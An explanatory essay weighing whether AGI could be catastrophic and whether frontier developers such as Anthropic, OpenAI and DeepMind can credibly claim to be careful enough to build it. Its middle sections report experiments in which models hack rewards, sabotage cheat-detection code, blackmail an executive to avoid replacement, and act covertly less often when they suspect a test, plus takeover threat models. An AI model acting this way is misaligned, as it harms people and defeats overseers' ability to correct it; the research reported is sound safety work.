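# Could AGI be catastrophic without careful guidance, and can its developers credibly claim to provide it?

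## The argument in five steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one. The three best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have continued to do so since May 2023, when their heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

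*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the shortest account of the argument. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-minded companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. This reasoning consists of five claims, and any developer can make the fifth about itself.

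1. People can build AGI, perhaps soon.
2. If they build it carelessly, the result could be catastrophic.
3. Care lowers that risk substantially.
4. Someone will build AGI whether or not any one developer abstains.
5. This developer is more careful than those who would otherwise lead.

The conclusion is that this developer should be a frontier developer, one of the companies training the most capable AI models of the day.

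Outsiders now have practical reasons to judge that conclusion, because lawmakers have proposals from AI companies to consider and anyone with a brokerage account can buy Anthropic shares. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked on 30 November 2026 for a federal power to temporarily halt the development of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence within hours. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq eleven days earlier, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

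### Steps 1 to 3: a case for care by everyone

Developers define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a higher threshold: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote in January 2026 that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further out.

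His confidence rests largely on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) already relied on them, but acknowledged that the whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded" and that people who build AI for a living might be biased in its favour.

The date could come sooner through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company hands a growing share of AI development to its own models, but that no system can yet design its successor unaided and it is not inevitable that one will. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubt that the evidence, mainly that AI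 now writes more of the code, shows much. One of them, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, sees a helpful tool and no cause for alarm. Anyone who agrees with him rejects the argument at step 1 or 2.

The word "soon" matters to the argument because if AGI were fifty years away, governments would have time to negotiate, researchers would have time to learn, and no company would need to rush to take the lead today.

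In step 2, "catastrophic" covers four outcomes: human extinction, a permanent loss of control, misuse that causes mass casualties, and a seizure of power by a few people. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The underlying problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In 2023 Anthropic explained the difficulty with a chess analogy. A novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, and people would face the same problem when supervising a system much more competent than themselves. Anthropic added that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well.

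Misuse can happen without any failure of alignment. A system that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon has done what its user intended. People could also use an aligned AI to seize power. Anthropic points out that people grabbing power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and that AI could replace them. It counts a takeover by its own employees, or by Anthropic itself, among the worst outcomes. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and dictatorship, distinguishes three possible dictators: the head of an AI company, a government, and the AI. Better alignment protects people against an AI that seizes power for itself, but it could also give a company head or a government a more obedient tool. It therefore matters which catastrophe a developer's promised care would prevent.

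Step 2 is about what could happen, so a probability of a few per cent would be enough to make it true. Amodei acknowledges that some or all of the risks he describes may never materialize. The strength of the evidence for the danger has to be judged separately.

The next step is that care can reduce the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed but depends on developers' choices. These include which safeguards against misuse they install and how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can examine its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Developers set out some of these choices in a safety framework, which is a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, for instance,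 sets goals for protecting models from theft and sabotage, for preventing dangerous use, and for alignment.

Whether care lowers the risk substantially depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and in 2023 Anthropic described three possibilities. Safe AI may be easy, with existing techniques already close to sufficient. In that case a careless developer would probably avoid a catastrophic accident too, although misuse and concentrated power would remain dangerous. It may be hard but feasible, in which case the outcome depends on a large scientific effort. Or it may be impossible, because people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, and then careful building achieves nothing and nobody should build. Step 3 is strongest if the problem is hard but feasible. However, the company noted that until very powerful systems exist, a world in which safe AI is impossible might look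 like one in which it is easy. Good behaviour in today's models is therefore weak evidence about how hard it will be to control much stronger ones. Amodei now believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

In OpenAI's 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, alignment research alone is not enough, and careful guidance must also include a limit on capability.

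If AGI is possible, carelessness could be ruinous, and care makes a large difference, then whoever builds AGI should be very careful. But these premises don't imply that any particular company should build it. A person could accept them all and still want a government laboratory to do the work, strict licences for all developers, or a treaty that halts development until the science is better.

### Steps 4 and 5: a case for one developer

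*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that because misaligned AGI could cause extinction, trying to build it is "a very bad idea", the opposite of the companies' conclusion. The post lists special circumstances that might make building it more reasonable. A less careful company or China might otherwise get there first, several rival AGIs might be more dangerous than one, or researchers might need today's large models to learn how to align larger ones that are coming regardless. The author wants each company to say publicly which of these reasons it relies on and which observable facts would make it stop.

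Anthropic gave the need for safety research at the frontier as a major reason for its own existence. It argued that many of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety techniques work only on large models, so safety researchers need access to the frontier. This argument is plausible, but it depends on step 4, because if nobody else were about to build such systems, there would be no rush to create them in order to study them.

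Step 4 itself is easy to stretch. What it claims is that one company's withdrawal would not prevent AGI, and present conditions support that: Amodei describes American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", in words that The Business Times quotes. Whether AGI would still arrive if all of those companies agreed to wait, or if their governments made them, is a much larger question. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and also undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he wants the industry to slow down. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, count Google DeepMind with Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that called for strict limits on the same day. Companies that sincerely ask for limits must believe that limits can work, which means that at least the pace of development is open to collective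 choice. (David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, doubts the sincerity and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".)

The companies may also be making step 4 true by acting on it. Each careful developer that joins because others are racing gives those others a reason to go faster. When Anthropic published its views in 2023, a reader in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* found the worldview cogent and said the most important disagreements were about how likely the company was to accelerate the race and how bad that would be.

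Step 5 compares the developer with whoever would lead without it. Being careful is not enough, and even being more careful than rivals may not be, because a careful company that speeds up everyone else could leave the world in more danger than before. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he argues that a leading company can also pull rivals toward better practices, a process he calls the "Race to the Top", and that Anthropic can in this way make AI less risky than it would be without the company.

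Step 5 depends on a quality that outsiders have little direct way to observe. Matuschak (2023), in a page of working notes titled *Anthropic*, records an early complaint about this from Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Habryka objected that Anthropic's plan relied heavily on trusting the company's leaders, though he did not consider the plan doomed. He said he could hardly tell their moral character apart from that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had just collapsed in fraud. Without that trust, he wrote, Anthropic was only "adding another player to an AI arms race".

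### How the five steps came together

People who wanted to build machines smarter than humans saw the danger from the start. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good mentioned this condition only in passing, and his opening sentence declared that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

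Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, took the condition more seriously. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence. Within a few years he decided that superintelligence would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and he turned to that problem instead. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the concern to a wide readership in 2014 with *Superintelligence*. He argued that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off, so a disaster would not require malice.

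Those writers argued that AI was dangerous, and the companies' founders added a reason to build it anyway. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. In February 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. Three months later he wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that their later litigation made public, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Those two claims are step 4 and the beginning of step 5. OpenAI opened that December. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Amodei and several colleagues left in 2021 to found Anthropic because they feared that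 OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely.

The same reasoning has now launched rival companies. Two of them can both be more careful than a third, but not more careful than each other. If Anthropic's founders judged OpenAI correctly in 2021, OpenAI's claim to step 5 was already doubtful. Yudkowsky never accepted the conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt. They hold that nobody now knows how to build superintelligence safely, so for them the argument fails at step 3, whichever company is ahead.

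### What would test each step

Step 1 has to rest on forecasts and the measured progress of AI systems, because inspecting a company cannot settle when AGI will arrive. Steps 2 and 3 can be assessed using experiments on how models behave and expert judgement about future models. Step 4 depends on how close the competitors are and whether they or their governments could agree to wait. Even if steps 4 and 5 were both true, whether they would justify building AGI is a question of logic and ethics as much as of evidence.

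Most of what an outsider can check about a particular developer bears on step 5. The company's statements about itself are only the claim to be tested. Evidence for or against it includes the company's written safety commitments, who has the power to overrule its leaders, the revenue or time it has given up, and the access it allows independent assessors and its own staff. Its handling of incidents bears on step 3 as well, because a serious failure at a company that was really trying suggests that trying may not be enough. A delay that sets the company back also bears on step 4 if rivals respond by slowing down too. So does its lobbying, because a developer that builds AGI only because others will should want laws that bind every developer, including itself.

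## Checking the danger: could AGI be catastrophic, and does care change the odds?

Whether the first three steps of the argument are true doesn't depend on which company makes it. One way to test them is to trace how each kind of catastrophe would happen and look for points where a careful developer could interrupt it.

### The routes to catastrophe

Loss of control begins with the way developers train modern AI systems, which is by scoring their behaviour rather than writing out rules for it. The system attempts a task, a person or a grading program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score only approximates what the developers want. If a programming task counts as solved once the tests pass, the system can score as well by tampering with the tests as by fixing the program. After enough such training,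 the system may pursue high scores, or something that merely coincided with them during training, instead of the goal its developers intended.

A weak AI system with the wrong goal is a nuisance, but one that can carry out long plans is more dangerous because, as Bostrom argued, power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith develops this argument in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He notes that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a capable power-seeking system would work against the people containing it. It might also behave well in tests, and for a long time after release, until it was likely to succeed if it resisted human control. By then people might have put it in charge of a great deal. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, notes in the L.A. Times' *Is there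 really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already delegate life-or-death decisions in war to AI.

A biological attack requires a person with a motive, specialist knowledge, materials and laboratory skill, and few people have all four. An AI system that coaches a novice can supply the knowledge and perhaps some of the skill, though the attacker can still fail in the laboratory. Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles, so a system that finds and exploits software flaws can do most of the work itself, in many copies at once. The harm becomes catastrophic if it reaches enough hospitals, power grids or banks. Developers can train models to refuse to help with attacks, screen users' requests and close suspicious accounts. But an attacker will choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so one company's safeguards only delay the danger until a careless company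 catches up.

Even an aligned system can be used to seize power. Its controller could use it to watch opponents and outproduce rivals, and would gradually stop needing the consent of the people whose work it had replaced. Each stage may look like ordinary efficiency. Care here means limiting who may give the system orders and what they may order.

Recursive self-improvement makes the other routes harder to block. Each generation of models arrives sooner, so testers have less time to find faults in the last one. They may have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, and the checkers could share the same faults. Carlsmith adds that faster progress turns a lead of a few months into a larger advantage, which also helps anyone trying to seize power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly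 because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. The evidence for a runaway process is weaker than the evidence for faster progress. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at further changes, but that such results do not demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

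### Carlsmith's calculation

In a paper written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith broke the loss-of-control route into six premises and gave each a probability of being true by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the probability that every premise is true.

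| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | If care halves the alignment premise | If a pessimist sets it at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems and afford to | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment: safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
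| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **2.6%** | **11.6%** |

The calculation multiplies the probabilities of its premises, so halving any one of them halves the total risk. On Carlsmith's original numbers, care that halves the probability of the alignment premise lowers the risk by about 2.6 percentage points. That only slightly improves the odds of surviving the century, but it saves a very large number of lives in expectation.

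Care can also lower the probabilities of the damage and disempowerment premises. Carlsmith put both well below certainty, largely because he expected smaller failures to come first and regulators, markets and frightened companies to respond. If care halved the probabilities of these two premises and the alignment premise, the total would fall to about 0.6 per cent. If a pessimist instead set all three at 90 per cent, the total would be 36 per cent. So someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain must believe that alignment is difficult, and also that people will deploy the systems anyway and fail to recover afterwards.

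A single company controls little of this. If it invented a cheap alignment method that everyone adopted, the alignment premise would become less likely for the whole world. But if the method is expensive or makes the system less useful, cautious developers who use it fall behind. Carlsmith expected less responsible developers to risk going without it, and others to feel pressure to follow.

He asked readers not to rely much on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also noted that the people he discussed the subject with most were "heavily selected" for being worried about it. The calculation leaves out misuse and human seizures of power. It also leaves out any AI takeover that doesn't fit the six premises, so he regarded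 the result as a lower bound even for the danger it covers.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises. The companies' own forecasts would also raise his original estimate, to 7.9 per cent if we treat the first premise as certain and keep his other numbers. He has since joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there.

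### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

Nobody can run an experiment on AGI before it exists. Researchers have instead tested separate links of the misalignment route on existing models.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, examined what happens when training rewards cheating. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it reports success. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the tricks worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the job in 12 per cent of runs. Standard safety training on chat-style questions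 restored good behaviour in chat but not in tasks where the model worked with tools on its own.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The experiment shows that rewarding the wrong thing can have wide effects and that a developer who understands the mechanism can suppress most of them. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the team supplied the tricks and picked the tasks. Betley and colleagues reported a similar spread of misbehaviour in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, including advice that AI should enslave people.

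In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues looked for behaviour closer to self-preservation. They gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real office. In a variant that prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

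That gap is a problem for anyone who relies on testing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) had already listed a system's ability to distinguish training from deployment among the preconditions for a takeover.

The most direct evidence on whether care works has the same difficulty. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues describe a joint project by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against covert action, which includes lying to users, secretly breaking rules and deliberately underperforming. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert action fell about thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were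 being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert action rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models think they are not being tested.

All of these models are at least a year old, and the tests were contrived. The second objection is somewhat weaker since July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test not designed to provoke an attack.

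In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio judged that, as of February, existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but that those abilities were improving. The experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. Models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The experts also noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

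### What researchers expect

The best-known survey of AI researchers is run by AI Impacts, a research group that has asked them about the future of the field four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. They received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

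On average, the researchers gave an 18.3 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 per cent thought machines that outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, yet almost half of them gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

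The survey also bears on whether AGI is coming soon. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than the estimate in the 2023 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when people could automate every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, which is a reason to treat both dates with caution.

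The 10 per cent figure calls for similar caution. Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and those who did may be more interested in the subject than the rest. Researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that people underrate the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings. Even a perfect sample would measure only opinion. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have argued that nobody can estimate such a risk reliably, because there are no past cases to count, no accepted theory to derive a number from, and no way to check a forecaster's record on events like this.

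Asking more respondents helps only if the new answers are independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models, and the result matched the researchers' median. He warns that the models are probably repeating published polls.

AI researchers also have more ordinary concerns than extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. About 70 per cent said the same about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 per cent said it about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different study, more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their main concern in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. A person can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more, from day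 to day, about something more likely.

Some surveys report much higher figures because they cover smaller catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered judgements from 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion, for example, counted as catastrophic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, so an event could meet both surveys' thresholds and still be a disaster from which a country recovers.

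Several researchers from the companies have given high estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, but also said that "the risk from present models is low", as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

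These estimates come from people who know the systems well and whose colleagues mostly share their concerns. Irving gave his in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

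These points make a confident estimate of zero hard to defend, and step 2 requires little more than that. They don't show that the probability is 10 per cent or any other number.

### Whether care is enough

How much care can achieve depends on whether making AI safe is easy, hard or impossible, the three possibilities Anthropic describes. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, takes a middle view. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that there was roughly a 50% chance of things going well even if people remained reckless. If he is right, perfect care could raise the chance of a good outcome by up to about 50 percentage points.

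Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think the danger is overstated. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that a system's abilities in a laboratory differ from its power in the world, because hospitals, banks and armies adopt new tools slowly and have their own reasons to keep people in charge. In their view, a system that caused havoc by misreading its instructions would fail at many smaller jobs first, so nobody would give it one where it could do catastrophic harm. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for instance against cyberattacks and epidemics, than depend on every model refusing every bad request.

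In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution and does not come with intelligence. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, also doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level AI, and he expects engineers to build limits into whatever does.

LeCun's objection mostly doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument, which treats power as a means to other goals and doesn't assume an AI has an urge to dominate. Slow adoption is a more serious obstacle to catastrophe, but it protects only against dangers that arise from customers' use of a system. A developer can run thousands of copies of a new system on its own computers before any bank or army has tried it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at OpenAI. Amodei wrote in September that an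 equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that this is a forecast, and that the actual attack hurt nobody and gave every developer a warning.

Amodei accepts the danger but thinks people can manage it, and in November he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Time is central to his case. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because trying to solve alignment on the models of the day was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels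 could greatly reduce the risk. Two of the experiments give him some support, because researchers found a form of misalignment and removed most of it by changing the training.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. He calls Amodei's position a belief in "operational excellence" and thinks even the best practices at Anthropic are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. His sharpest criticism is that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such a system safely, or why the company would notice in time if it could not. The criticism is fair, because "very small" is not a numerical estimate, and a thirtyfold reduction in misbehaviour among models that people can still overrule doesn't show how to control a model they can't overrule.

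Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that rewarding good behaviour in training doesn't determine what a system will want once it has options its training never covered. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having children yet didn't stop them from inventing contraception. They also argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but that the first failure to align a system capable of overpowering humanity would leave nobody to learn from it. On this view, using the same methods more carefully would only delay the catastrophe.

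The best reply to the pessimists is that they draw near-certainty from an argument with many uncertain steps. Amodei contends that they assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, when actual models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology* objected that pessimists have argued carefully for this conclusion rather than assuming it. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also accused Amodei of attacking a straw man when he dismissed "doomerism". Carlsmith's calculation shows how much the pessimists have to establish, since even probabilities of 90 per cent for the premises about alignment, damage and disempowerment leave the total far from certainty. Yudkowsky replies that such calculations risk what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people who split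 an argument into many steps tend to give each one a moderate probability, so the product comes out low however strong the argument is. Carlsmith took that risk seriously and redid his calculation with three premises. He again got about 5 per cent, but admitted that he had grown used to the longer version.

Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky, Soares and Mowshowitz about whether methods that work on systems weaker than their overseers will keep working on stronger ones. Both sides expect training to improve the behaviour of today's models, so another fall in the blackmail rate on a familiar test would do little to show who is right about care.

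To test this, a developer about to train a more capable model could publish the methods it plans to use and how often it expects the model to misbehave. Outsiders would then run tests that the developer had never seen. If such predictions held over several generations, Amodei's confidence would begin to look justified. If each generation failed in a new way that nobody had predicted, and developers patched it afterwards, his critics would have the better explanation. The tests would have to work even on models that recognise when they are being tested. One approach is to interfere with the internal signals that represent this recognition and check whether the model still behaves well.

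Researchers can also test whether they can find a bad goal when they know a model has one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Finding goals that arose by accident in models that outperform their auditors would be much stronger evidence for Amodei.

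Failures in these tests would be more informative than successes. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a long run of good results and still say that the decisive test comes only when a system is able to win. No experiment on weaker models can fully answer that objection. Amodei's promise to stop if he concluded that safe AI was impossible would be more credible if he named the results that would persuade him.

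## What each developer says makes it the right one

Even if care reduces the danger, a developer that wants to justify building AGI has to show that it would be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead. Seven companies have explained why they are suited to the job. People who had left DeepMind or OpenAI started four of them, usually after losing confidence in someone they had worked with.

### DeepMind, and OpenAI's answer to it

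Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 without claiming to be safer than anyone else. Hassabis told investors that the company would solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else", he recalled in a conversation McDowell (2026) wrote up for Stanford's business school. Legg already feared AI, and according to TIME he has since led the team that tries to make AGI behave as its creators intend. Google bought the company in 2014. Google DeepMind now describes its work as building AI "safely and responsibly", without naming a rival that would do worse.

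Altman told Musk, his fellow OpenAI founder, that someone other than Google should build AGI first. A month later, he proposed using the technology for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including him and Musk, would decide difficult cases. By November 2015 he also planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it made public.

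OpenAI (December 2015) announced itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. It also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to its website as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely".

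In private, the founders worried about Hassabis in particular. Musk, a competitor, wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". But Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). Musk also had a complaint that didn't depend on Hassabis's character. He testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

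Within two years the founders were making the same objection to each other. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and said it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had influenced their own decisions.

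Musk ended the talks the same day and left OpenAI in February 2018. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Entrepreneur, he said its chance of success was zero and planned to build a competing AGI inside Tesla.

OpenAI's main claim today is about who will hold power. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) presents a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power in "a few companies, governments, or individuals". The company has also long argued for releasing models gradually. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) argues that experience with weaker systems lets society adapt and makes it less likely that people will have only one chance to get AGI right.

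In an August interview, described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman repeated his warning about a handful of companies controlling AI. He was believed to mean Amodei, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. If so, the head of OpenAI, which was created as a counterweight to Google, was warning about Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded.

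### The companies founded by people who left OpenAI

The blog Astral Codex Ten traces Anthropic's origins to arguments inside OpenAI about competition. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could avert an arms race by building a coalition of AI companies. He later told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. According to the blog, Amodei led a faction that cared more about safety, decided that Altman didn't keep his promises, and left with his allies. This is largely one side's account of the quarrel.

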